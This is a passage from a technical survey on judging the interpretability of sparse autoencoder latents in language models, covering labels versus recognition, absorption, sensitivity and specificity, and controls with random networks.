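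The formula doesn't refer to words. It assigns the same description length to a latent that fires on 1,000 recipes as to one that fires on 1,000 passages chosen at random, provided that their activations are distributed in the same way. Ayonrinde and colleagues say in a footnote that describing the latents in natural language would be an additional step. They don't claim that every latent needs a short label, so Paulo and Belrose read more into the paper than it contains. One of its results even favours the view that a latent doesn't need a label. For images of handwritten digits, the shortest description came from latents that look like pen strokes, which people can recognise at a glance but would struggle to describe exactly.

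Another part of the paper gives better support for labels. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people must be able to understand each latent separately, because there are far too many combinations of latents to hold in mind. The explanation of several latents together should then be the sum of their individual explanations, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "the big blue bouncy ball".

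Short labels make it easier to follow many latents at once. If 65 latents are active on a token and each has a five-word label, a reader has 325 words to read. If each has 20 examples of 32 tokens instead, she has 41,600 tokens to read. This is a strong practical argument for labels, but it doesn't show that a latent without a label has no clear meaning.

### What each side gives up

Without words, it's hard to check that two people have recognised the same thing. A researcher can pass on the activating examples for a colleague to learn from. But one of them might learn "birds" and the other "beaks" from the examples for the unit that responds to feathers, and they could agree on nearly every image without noticing the difference.

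When latents are described in words, the vocabulary may be too small. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses the most restricted vocabulary, a fixed list. For photographs of birds, the list has 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of a body part. The score depends on how well the latents reproduce each attribute, so a latent that responds to birds photographed against the light would add nothing to the score. The paper acknowledges that the quality and detail of the annotations limit what it can measure.

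Free text is less restrictive, but Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) warn in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that their written descriptions may miss complex grammatical structures and algorithmic concepts.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They argue that existing words therefore can't be enough to understand AI, and they propose inventing new ones. As a proof of concept, they used one new word to control the length of a language model's responses and another to make its responses more varied.

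A new word could make an unnamed pattern easier to discuss. But anyone can invent a word for any latent, even one that fires on unrelated inputs, so a name would not be evidence that the latent is interpretable. The evidence would come from people learning the word from some examples and then applying it correctly to others. That is very close to the recognition that Paulo and Belrose ask for.

### Good latents with bad labels

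Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give an example of a label that failed although the latent worked. They used latents as classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they found the single latent that did best and had GPT-4o label it.

In a task about Italy, the best latent had an AUC of 0.989. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so this latent would misrank about 11 in 1,000 such pairs. Its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". One guess is that GPT-4o saw lists of authors with Italian surnames. Someone who had only the label wouldn't expect the latent to fire on Italian text in general, so it would score badly on a test of predictability.

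The AUC doesn't prove that "Italian concepts" is the right label. It comes from one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues chose the latent from 128 candidates. Another of their latents detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the text into French. "Italian concepts" might similarly be too broad, but it is clearly closer than GPT-4o's label.

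Bad labels can also change the result for a whole group of latents. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each judged 50 latents, using a label to decide which of two similar texts activates the latent. They got 43.67 right on average with labels from the paper's own method, compared with 31.67 with labels from another method and the 25 expected from guessing. Both methods seem to have labeled the same latents, in which case the difference comes from the labels. A researcher who used only the weaker method might have concluded that most of these latents were barely interpretable.

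### Separating the ways a label can mismatch

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to show where the mismatch lies by giving each description several scores. Three of them concern what activates the latent:

- Clarity: a language model writes new text from the description. Does the latent respond more strongly to it than to ordinary text?
- Responsiveness: a language model rates whether natural passages, taken from different activation levels, express the concept. Are activations stronger on those that do?
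- Purity: among the same passages, do the strongest activations fall only on the concept?

(A fourth, faithfulness, concerns the model's output.) Clarity and responsiveness are both the AUC rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 1:

$$G=|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$$

Purity is the average precision. To compute it, the researchers rank the passages from strongest to weakest activation. At each passage that expresses the concept, they note what share of the passages so far do so, and then they average these shares. If the concept appears in the first, third and fourth of five passages, purity is

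$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{4}\right)\approx 0.81$$

One latent in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low, because ordinary text about belts doesn't activate the latent. Responsiveness and purity were high, because the passages that do activate it contain the word. This combination suggests that the latent is reasonable but its label isn't precise enough. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of latents with low clarity and moderate to high scores on the other two measures.

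Another latent had a description that captured its main concept, but its purity was low. Puri and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent is polysemantic. That inference is less safe, because purity also depends on which model writes the label. For latents from one autoencoder, the average purity was 0.35 when Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, wrote the labels, and 0.73 when GPT-4o did. A researcher with only the Llama labels could easily have attributed the low purity to the latents.

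The labeller can also affect which autoencoder looks better. Puri and colleagues measured clarity for two sizes of autoencoder, using their own labels and existing ones from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with their labels:

| Autoencoder | Neuronpedia labels | Puri and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 65,000 latents | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The smaller autoencoder scores higher than the larger one when both use the same set of labels. But comparing the smaller one's score under the Neuronpedia labels (0.43) with the larger one's score under the new labels (0.46) would suggest the opposite. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes the concepts harder for the labeller to express. If so, the lower scores don't mean that the latents are more muddled.

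FADE doesn't require a latent to have a single meaning. A latent can respond to unrelated topics as long as its description covers them all, so "recipes or chemistry procedures" would be an acceptable description of the recipe latent.

### Five labels for one unit

Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, gives each unit five descriptions. They take 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sort them into five clusters by content, and have a language model describe each cluster. They then measure how similar the five descriptions are. Very similar descriptions suggest that the unit is monosemantic.

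OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic". Its PRISM descriptions include quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. A single label would have had to leave out most of these or be very vague.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues generate text that fits it and compute an AUC for how well the unit's activations separate this text from other text. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of their method's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes only one. Having five attempts is an advantage, since the best of five still averaged 0.65 when Kopf and colleagues swapped descriptions between neurons at random. Before swapping, the mean over all five descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as for the earlier method. So at least one of the five usually describes something the neuron responds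 to, but a typical one is no better than the earlier method's single description.

The results for sparse autoencoders were weaker. The best of each latent's five descriptions scored an average of 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for a Gemma model (chance is 0.5). Yet the descriptions of a Gemma latent were more alike than those of any other kind of unit in the study. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than latents. The method may also be poorly suited to latents, because it selects passages by their average activation over 512 tokens, and a latent that fires on a single word barely raises that average.

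One of the researchers also labelled the clusters for six units by hand, without seeing the model's descriptions, and rated how mixed each unit was. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic measure. For a unit that responds to time, the researcher and the model wrote similar labels. For a more mixed unit, the researcher wrote "separation" and "encryption", while the model wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences".

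Six units and one rater are very little evidence, but the result suggests when a bad label should count against a latent. One bad label could easily be the labeller's mistake. If several careful labellers fail, or give unrelated labels, the latent becomes a more likely cause.

### Four kinds of latent

Coherence and describability are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Someone can describe it briefly | Nobody can describe it briefly |
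|---|---|---|
| **The examples belong together** | The latent for Arabic script | An invented latent for passages with a certain solemn rhythm. Readers pick them out easily, but their labels ("religious", "old-fashioned", "sad") all predict badly |
| **The examples don't belong together** | Neuron 3815, if a list of its concepts counts as a brief description | An invented latent that fires on a tax form, a love poem and a list of bus stops |

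The Italian latent probably belongs with the Arabic one. "Italian" is a short description, even though GPT-4o didn't find it.

A single verdict always merges some of these cases, and which ones depends on the question:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do the examples belong together? | Arabic script, Italian, solemn rhythm | Neuron 3815, the jumble |
| Is there an explanation? | Arabic script, Italian, neuron 3815 | Solemn rhythm, the jumble |
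| Does the automatic label predict well? | Arabic script, and neuron 3815 if the label lists its concepts | Italian, solemn rhythm, the jumble |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked the second question in their Gated study. A rater who answered no may have seen no pattern, or may have seen one she couldn't explain. A no to the third question is the least informative, because it doesn't distinguish a latent that someone could easily relabel from one that has no pattern at all.

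Kim and colleagues designed their system, DECODE, to separate such cases. The user first looks for a pattern in the activating examples, then compares it with descriptions from three language models. If she finds no pattern, she marks the latent as "noisy activation", a fault in the autoencoder. If she sees a pattern that the descriptions miss, she chooses "missed syntax" for something like a shared word ending, or "missed context" for a topic, domain or tone.

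This would solve the problem for the Italian latent. The solemn latent would probably be classed as "missed context". The suggested remedy for that is to generate a better description, which won't help if nobody can write one.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

Whether the solemn latent is a rare curiosity or a common case is something researchers could find out. They would need to test recognition and labels on the same latents, with people in every role:

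1. One group takes the intruder test, with intruders that resemble the genuine examples. They also say whether each latent's examples show one concept or several, because the latent for tennis and volcanoes can do well in the intruder test.
2. A second group reads the activating examples, and several people independently write a short label for each latent.
3. A third group sees only a label and predicts which new passages activate the latent.
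4. A fourth group makes the same predictions after seeing only the activating examples.

If the fourth group gets 90% right for some latent while the third gets about 60% with every label, people can recognise the pattern but nobody has managed to put it into words. Requiring a label would exclude such latents even though people understand them, and how much that matters depends on how many there are. The experiment couldn't prove that no good label exists, but a good label becomes less likely as more people try and fail to write one.

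The third group would also need a control in which some people receive another latent's label, since people may be able to answer correctly without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that one set of fuzzing questions could almost always be answered correctly by ignoring the label and choosing "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked. On text without this cue, simulation scores for 49 latents averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels did contain useful information that the fuzzing scores couldn't show.

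No published study seems to have done all of this with people. Paulo and Belrose did part of it by comparing human accuracy in the intruder test with label-based scores for the same 56 latents. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Noise in the human scores explains some of the disagreement but probably not all of it, since Claude's intruder scores correlated much more strongly with people's. Coherent latents tend to have labels that predict well, but there are many exceptions, and the correlations don't show how many of these are clear latents with poor labels.

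Jedryszek and Crook's protein study came closest to the full design, though a language model did the judging and the describing. After the intruder test, they had the model describe each latent separately, turned the descriptions into predictions, and checked these against databases of known protein features. They tested the descriptions' claims about the type of amino acid separately from those about the context, such as binding zinc.

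Jedryszek and Crook tested the descriptions of the 17 latents that passed the intruder test. Every claim about the amino acid held up, and the claims about context held up in 11 of the 16 cases they could test. In the other five, the latent had passed as coherent but part of its description lacked support. Jedryszek and Crook say that such a failure doesn't make the latent uninterpretable, and that some of their tests had too little data to confirm a true description.

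Conversely, the zinc latent narrowly failed the intruder test, but its description predicted correctly when checked. It is the only failing latent with a reported check of this kind, so nobody knows how many of the other 123 also have descriptions that would predict correctly.

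## Whether a latent must fire every time its concept appears

The evidence for the zinc latent's label covers only the residues on which the latent fires, so it doesn't show how many zinc-binding sites don't activate it. A label can fit everything that activates a latent even if the latent doesn't fire on most of what the label describes.

Suppose the recipe latent stopped firing on chemistry procedures and fired only on the same 400 recipes. Raters would find it coherent and consistent across activation strengths, the label "recipes" would describe every example that activates it, and its specificity would be 100%. But it would not fire on the other 1,200 recipes, so anyone who used the label to predict where it fires would be wrong about three quarters of all recipes.

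A rater could read all 400 activating examples without seeing any of the 1,200, because the page leaves those out. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) makes the same point about a latent for harmful requests. The latent's activating examples may all be harmful requests, but they can't show whether it fires on every harmful request.

Random inactive passages help very little, as a calculation in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows. A neuron fires on "2000" but not on "2001", and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored labels on ten passages, five with top activations and five random. This label loses marks only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of passages do, the chance of that is

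$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.5\%$$

So a label that is wrong about half of what it names would nearly always get a perfect score.

Some researchers consider a latent with a gap like this uninterpretable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call a latent interpretable if it behaves the way it appears to after a reasonable inspection of its activations. The latent that fires on 400 recipes appears to respond to recipes in general, so it is not interpretable by this definition, although it would pass any test based on its page alone.

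### Why specificity might come first, and why it isn't enough

Bricken and colleagues measured both rates but took more care over specificity, which they consider more important for ruling out polysemanticity. A latent that fires only in one rare and specific context doesn't respond to unrelated things, however often it fails to fire in that context.

Specificity is also the more useful rate for explaining a particular output, because the researcher starts from the latents that are active and needs to know what their activity means.

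Someone who wants to detect a concept also needs to learn something when the latent doesn't fire, and the recipes-only latent is almost useless for this. Recipes make up 0.16% of the million passages in the collection, and still make up 0.12% of those on which the latent doesn't fire. If the concept were harmful requests instead of recipes, a monitor that relied on this latent would miss three quarters of them.

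Poor sensitivity also limits what a researcher can learn about the model. Tian and colleagues point out that studying a latent that fires on all harmful requests can reveal how the model handles such requests in general. If the latent fires on only some of them, the findings may apply only to those.

### Testing labels on sentences written to fit them

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured both rates for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew them from about 1,700 neurons whose labels were among the best available, each scoring at least 0.8 on simulation. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also collected text that activates the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fit the label.

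The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels (sensitivity), and 50% of the test words that activated a neuron fitted its label (specificity). The study calls the first figure precision and the second recall, because it treats the label as a test for the neuron. Chanin and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the latent as a test for the concept.

These results show that a good simulation score is weak evidence that a neuron fires wherever its label applies. They don't show whether the mismatch comes from the neuron or the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". GPT-4 may have written a poor label for a neuron that behaves quite regularly.

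### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues found that the autoencoder itself can cause a latent not to fire when its concept appears. They tested latents that seem to recognise a word's first letter, because the correct answer is beyond dispute. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and a published collection of autoencoders for it. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly, and picked the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's.

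In one autoencoder, latent 6510 appears to respond to tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. In a sample prompt it fired on every S word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired there instead.

The model could still identify S as the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the first letter, set latents to zero one at a time, and measured how much each change weakened the right answer. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction before setting it to zero, the effect disappeared. So this latent also carries the information that the word starts with S. They say that it has absorbed the broader concept.

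Training encourages this because it rewards the autoencoder for keeping activations few and small. Suppose **s** is the direction for "starts with S" and **w** is the direction for "short", so the activation vector for "short" is **s** + **w**. The autoencoder can rebuild this vector with two latents, one for each direction. It can also give the "short" latent the direction **s** + **w** and leave the "starts with S" latent off, which produces the same result with only one active latent.

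Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. They let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the first latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the second an activation of 1, while the second latent's direction becomes **w** + δ**s**. The autoencoder rebuilds the vector perfectly for any δ, and the average total activation of the two latents is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta)+p_{\text{S only}}$$

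where the two probabilities are for tokens with both concepts and tokens with only the broader one. The total falls as δ rises, so training pushes towards full absorption.

They also trained a small autoencoder on artificial data, where the right answer was known. A broad concept was present 25% of the time, and a narrow one, which appeared only together with it, 5%. After training, the latent for the broad concept did not fire when the narrow one was present. It therefore missed a fifth of its cases, a sensitivity of 80%, but every example that activated it did contain the broad concept.

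When the strength of the broad concept varied, its latent sometimes fired weakly instead of not firing at all. Its activation was 0.22 when both concepts were at full strength, compared with 1.00 when the broad concept appeared alone. This suggests that some of the weak activations that trouble raters could also come from clear instances of the concept that a narrower latent has partly absorbed.

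Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had trained. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and a single other latent clearly takes over. But they measured absorption only on spelling, so their results don't show how often it affects concepts like recipes or harmful requests.

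In the experiments, the first-letter latents tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity when few latents were active on each token, and the reverse when many were active. A researcher who looks only at activating examples, and so judges specificity alone, will therefore tend to prefer autoencoders whose latents miss more occurrences of their concept.

### New text that resembles the examples

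In the spelling tests, the researchers knew which concept to look for. Usually they have only a label, which might be wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by testing sensitivity without a label:

1. They collect 15 activating examples of a latent, ten from the top and five from the rest of the range.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the examples and writes ten new texts like them.
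3. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

In early trials, adding a label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The researchers think this was because some labels were too general.

They applied the test to an autoencoder with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents they examined, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of whether a label predicts activations. Among those 1,347, 82 (6%) fired on at most five of the ten new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most two.

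With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent that fires on 70% of such texts overall would score 50% or less about 15% of the time. It would almost never score 20% or less, so chance is less likely to explain the 23 that did. Either way, most latents with good labels also did well on this test.

A low score might mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, annotators compared new texts with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 imitations that had failed to activate a latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 genuine activating texts. The difference of four percentage points amounts to about one of those 24 texts.

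This result is a problem for judging latents by coherence alone. Paulo and Belrose's definition, taken literally, already requires some sensitivity, because a person must be able to tell activating from non-activating examples. People mostly couldn't do that here. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test doesn't detect the problem because its intruders come from other latents.

But the concept in Tian and colleagues' test is only as broad as the latent's examples. If the examples are all cake recipes, the imitations will be too, and a perfect score won't show that the latent fires on soup recipes. Ten imitations for an S latent would probably not include "short" either, so the test could miss the kind of gap that absorption causes.

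The researchers also had to exclude rare latents and those that often failed to fire when the text around the active token was shortened. This removed 79% of the latents they sampled from autoencoders with a million latents. Among those that remained, average sensitivity was 0.85 to 0.87, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 latents. Larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, so one would expect sensitivity to drop if narrow latents take cases away from broader ones.

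*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) rewrites texts without changing their meaning and checks whether the latent stays active. It warns that some latents may rightly respond to wording that a rewrite changes. For example, a latent for typos should stop firing when a rewrite corrects the spelling. So failing this test counts against a label only if the label describes meaning rather than form.

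Artificial data is built from known concepts, so there is no doubt about when each one is present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data from 16,384 features, matches each latent with the feature it fits best, and computes precision and recall. But such data can't show how finely a real language model divides its concepts.

### Several latents for one concept

The usual reply is that the autoencoder still represents the concept, because another latent fires where the first one doesn't. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, an Arabic latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a second latent fired in exactly those places. Arabic characters are also often split into two tokens, and the main latent fires only on the last token while a third latent fires on the first.

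The main latent's correlation with the program that detects Arabic script was 0.74, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. If activations were simply on or off, the correlation for a rare concept would be roughly the square root of the two rates multiplied together. With a specificity of 81%, that gives a sensitivity of about

$$\frac{0.74^2}{0.81}\approx 68\%$$

This is only a rough guide, since the real correlation also depends on how strongly the latent fires. But it suggests that the latent fails to fire on a substantial share of Arabic tokens and is still a good detector of Arabic text, because a text gives it many chances to fire.

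Bricken and colleagues attribute the base64 latent's low correlation of 0.38 mostly to their program, but the latent did miss some base64 text. It tends to fire on letters, and a second latent fires on single digits.

The split between letters and digits helps the model predict the next token. Its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, joins two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit can't be another digit. Accordingly, the digit latent gives digits much less support as the next token than the letter latent does. A smaller autoencoder had one latent that seemed to fire on all base64 text. A rater who marked the letter latent down for missing digits would be penalising the larger autoencoder for representing a real distinction.

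*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates how to give partial credit. In its example, a latent for words that start with S fires on seven of ten such words, and other latents cover the remaining three. The paper calls these three "not pure false negatives", although the first latent's sensitivity is still 70%.

Groups of latents seem to represent some concepts better than single latents do. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a set of complementary latents matched bird attributes better than one latent did for all four kinds of autoencoder. However, according to the paper, a larger pool of latents also produces more matches by chance.

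The study of GPT-2 XL neurons shows how serious that risk can be. Its researchers trained a probe on groups of neurons with similar labels and tested how well it detected the labelled concept. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons. These are the F1 scores:

| Neurons in the group | Similar labels | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
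| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the labels hardly mattered. A probe can learn to detect a concept from a group even if nobody would associate the group's members with that concept. So besides showing that a group covers a concept, someone should be able to pick the members from their labels and do clearly better than with a random group.

By that standard, the Arabic latents do well because each is recognisably about Arabic. Absorption is harder to excuse. The activating examples of latent 1085 all contain the word "short", so a rater would have little reason to add "starts with S" to its label. To detect S words reliably, a researcher would need to find every such latent.

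### Narrower labels and lists of exceptions

Another reply is to narrow the label so that it excludes the cases where the latent doesn't fire. This sometimes works very well. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Each looks insensitive if its label is "starts with L", but not if the label specifies lowercase or capital. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of split harmful.

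For latent 6510, the equivalent would be "starts with S, except 'short'". Jin and colleagues describe such a latent as "starts with S (except for short/small)". Descriptions like these are accurate for the words someone has checked, but they don't help predict whether the latent will fire on other words that start with S.

In an invented example, a latent does not fire on 30 of 1,000 S words, with no visible pattern. A researcher tests half of the words, finds 15 exceptions, and adds them to the label. Her label is now perfect on those 500 words, but the other 500 still contain 15 exceptions, so the sensitivity there is still 97%. If the latent had failed to fire on all capitalised words, she could have noticed the rule in the first half and predicted every exception in the second.

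A narrower label therefore repairs the failure if it predicts silent cases that its author hasn't seen. The real examples differ in how well they meet this test:

| Unit and its first label | Silent cases | Narrower label | Does it predict new silent cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, "starts with L" | Capital "L" | "Starts with lowercase l" | Yes |
| Latent, "base64" | Single digits | "Letters in base64" | Probably |
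| Latent, "Arabic script" | "al-" and the first part of split characters | "Arabic script, apart from these" | Largely, for a reader who knows how the model divides characters |
| Neuron, "days of the week" | Days that don't follow "on" | "Days of the week after 'on'" | Partly, since the paper also lists "every Wednesday" as a correct activation for this label |
| Latent, "starts with S" | "short" | "Starts with S, except 'short'" | No |

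The general rule for the last row is that the latent doesn't fire when a narrower latent has absorbed the case. A reader who has only the text can't apply this rule, because she would also need to look at the other latents. Even then, she couldn't assume that every narrow latent absorbs the broad concept.

A gap can also look arbitrary because nobody has found the rule yet. Bricken and colleagues at first saw no pattern in when a third base64 latent fired, but when they decoded the strings, they found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text characters. Raters reading the encoded strings would almost certainly have missed this.

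The same may be true of the 1,200 recipes that leave the recipe latent at zero. Raters could look for a rule that separates these recipes from the ones that activate the latent if their page showed examples of both. If they found one, they could write a narrower label and test it on other recipes. If they didn't, they should keep the label "recipes" and print the latent's sensitivity, 25%, next to it.

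## Whether the latent's effect on the model counts

A latent could fire on every recipe and on nothing else, and still have no effect on what the model writes. It would meet all four criteria, because raters can check each one by looking only at inputs. Some researchers think meeting these criteria isn't enough to make a latent interpretable.

An autoencoder learns from a network's activations, which reflect both the input text and what the network does with it. Some latents might therefore describe patterns in the text that the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by comparing the trained model's latents with those from the copy with shuffled weights.

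### How two scores reversed the order

Bricken and colleagues scored latents from the trained and shuffled models in two ways. The shuffled model's latents had the higher median score when Claude predicted activations from labels, but the trained model's latents did better when a person applied the 14-point rubric.

Many of the shuffled model's latents fire on a single token, so a label such as "the word 'file'" predicts them almost perfectly. The others fire on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and Claude predicted them about as badly as it predicted neurons. Among latents that respond to more than one token, those from the trained model scored higher.

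A median can hide how a minority of latents score. In an invented example, 60 of 100 shuffled latents score 0.8 and the other 40 score 0.1, while 30 of 100 trained latents score 0.7 and the other 70 score 0.5. The shuffled latents have the higher median (0.8 against 0.5) but the lower mean (0.52 against 0.56).

The rubric lowers the scores of the single-token latents too, because it includes points for logit effects. Shuffling also scrambles the weights that lead from a latent to the output, so the tokens that the latent raises have nothing to do with its label. The best possible score for a shuffled latent is therefore 11. Here it is beside an invented latent from the trained model that scores 12, the median for that model:

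| Rating | "The word 'file'", shuffled model | "Legal text about leases", trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3 | 3 |
| Fit of the examples | 5 | 4 |
| Fit of the raised tokens | 0 | 3 |
| Gap in effect size | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **12** |
| **Total without logit effects** | **11** | **9** |

Without logit effects, the order reverses, so two careful raters could disagree about which of two latents is more interpretable just because one of them counts effects. The rubric also favoured the trained model because the annotator gave many shuffled latents a score of 0.

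The latent for "file" affects the shuffled model's output, but in a way that makes no sense. The rubric therefore requires a latent to have an effect that fits its label.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on much larger models. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on several layers of five versions of each:

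- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each matrix kept its mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the model's input
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so that the same word looked different each time.

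Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder, then used those labels in the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The detection test gave similar results. In the smallest model, the random versions did worse than the trained one.

The control kept all its trained weights and still failed. So what these scores mainly need seems to be a consistent representation of each word at the input, which a random network can pass on. A simplified case shows how. If an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix **W** gives

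$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}\approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The directions have changed, but every activation *f*ᵢ is the same. If an autoencoder finds the new directions, its latents will fire on exactly the same text and get the same verdicts on all four criteria. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues found evidence that these steps can preserve such structure or even add to it, but they did not determine whether preservation or addition explains their results.

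One latent from a fully randomised model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The pattern is easy to see, but it is in the spelling, which the network didn't have to learn. Latents like this are also common in trained models. One of Heap and colleagues' examples from the trained version fires on the word "security".

To measure the difference, they calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

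$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The calculation covers only the strongest examples. Entropy rose from early layers to late ones in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random models and did not rise. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a good fuzzing score, so one label covered many different words.

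Entropy would distinguish the two kinds of model better than the fuzzing score does, but it doesn't measure meaning. A latent that fires on unrelated words has high entropy, as the latents in the control did.

Heap and colleagues write that automated scores separated trained from random models in Bricken and colleagues' study. That is true of the latents that respond to several tokens, but the overall median favoured the shuffled model. Both studies therefore suggest that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that trained networks contain nothing more than random ones. They tested only one family of models, and they cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A chess concept such as a knight fork may not correspond to a rare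 symbol in the input, so a random network has less to pass on from the input.

Someone who defines interpretability as coherence could accept all these results. The latent for "Stark" is easy to understand, so a test of whether people can understand latents should give it a high score. The results are a problem only for researchers who want to use the score to learn about the network.

### What effects add

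A latent's effects on the model are harder to explain away as patterns in the text. The autoencoder in Bricken and colleagues' study was trained without information about what the rest of the model did with the activations, so if a latent that fires on Arabic script also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the match must come from the model. Their requirements for a useful set of latents therefore include that people can interpret each latent's effects and that these effects agree with what activates it.

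They tested this by giving Claude a latent's label and 100 tokens. Half came from the tokens whose probability the latent raises most, and half were chosen at random. Claude had to decide which tokens could plausibly come next when the latent was active. Its median accuracy was 74% for latents, 53% for neurons and 50% (chance) for the shuffled model.

Logit effects can still overstate what a latent does. The latent may activate too weakly to matter, or only where other latents make the same tokens very unlikely. So the researchers also set latents to zero and checked which predictions got worse. For the Arabic latent, these were predictions of Arabic tokens. When they instead held latents at a high activation, the model wrote text that matched the latents' labels.

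A latent's effects can also explain activations that look like mistakes. The DNA latent fires on the punctuation before TCT in the string "5'-TCT", although punctuation isn't DNA. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. We would expect a latent that helps the model predict DNA to fire there, but a rater who saw only inputs might mark the activation as an error.

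The inputs may even suggest the wrong effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and makes tokens about war more likely. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who knew only the inputs could predict well when the latent fires, but wouldn't expect the text the model wrote if she increased the latent's activation.

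Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on a latent's activating examples with two kinds based on its effects on the model. For the first kind, they multiplied the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits, and listed the tokens with the highest and lowest results. For the second, they raised the latent's activation while the model read 32 random passages, and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. A language model then wrote a description from each list.

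The researchers tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the latent more on average than the other five. In the output test, they increased the activation of the latent and of two random latents, and a judge chose which of the three resulting sets of text fitted the description.

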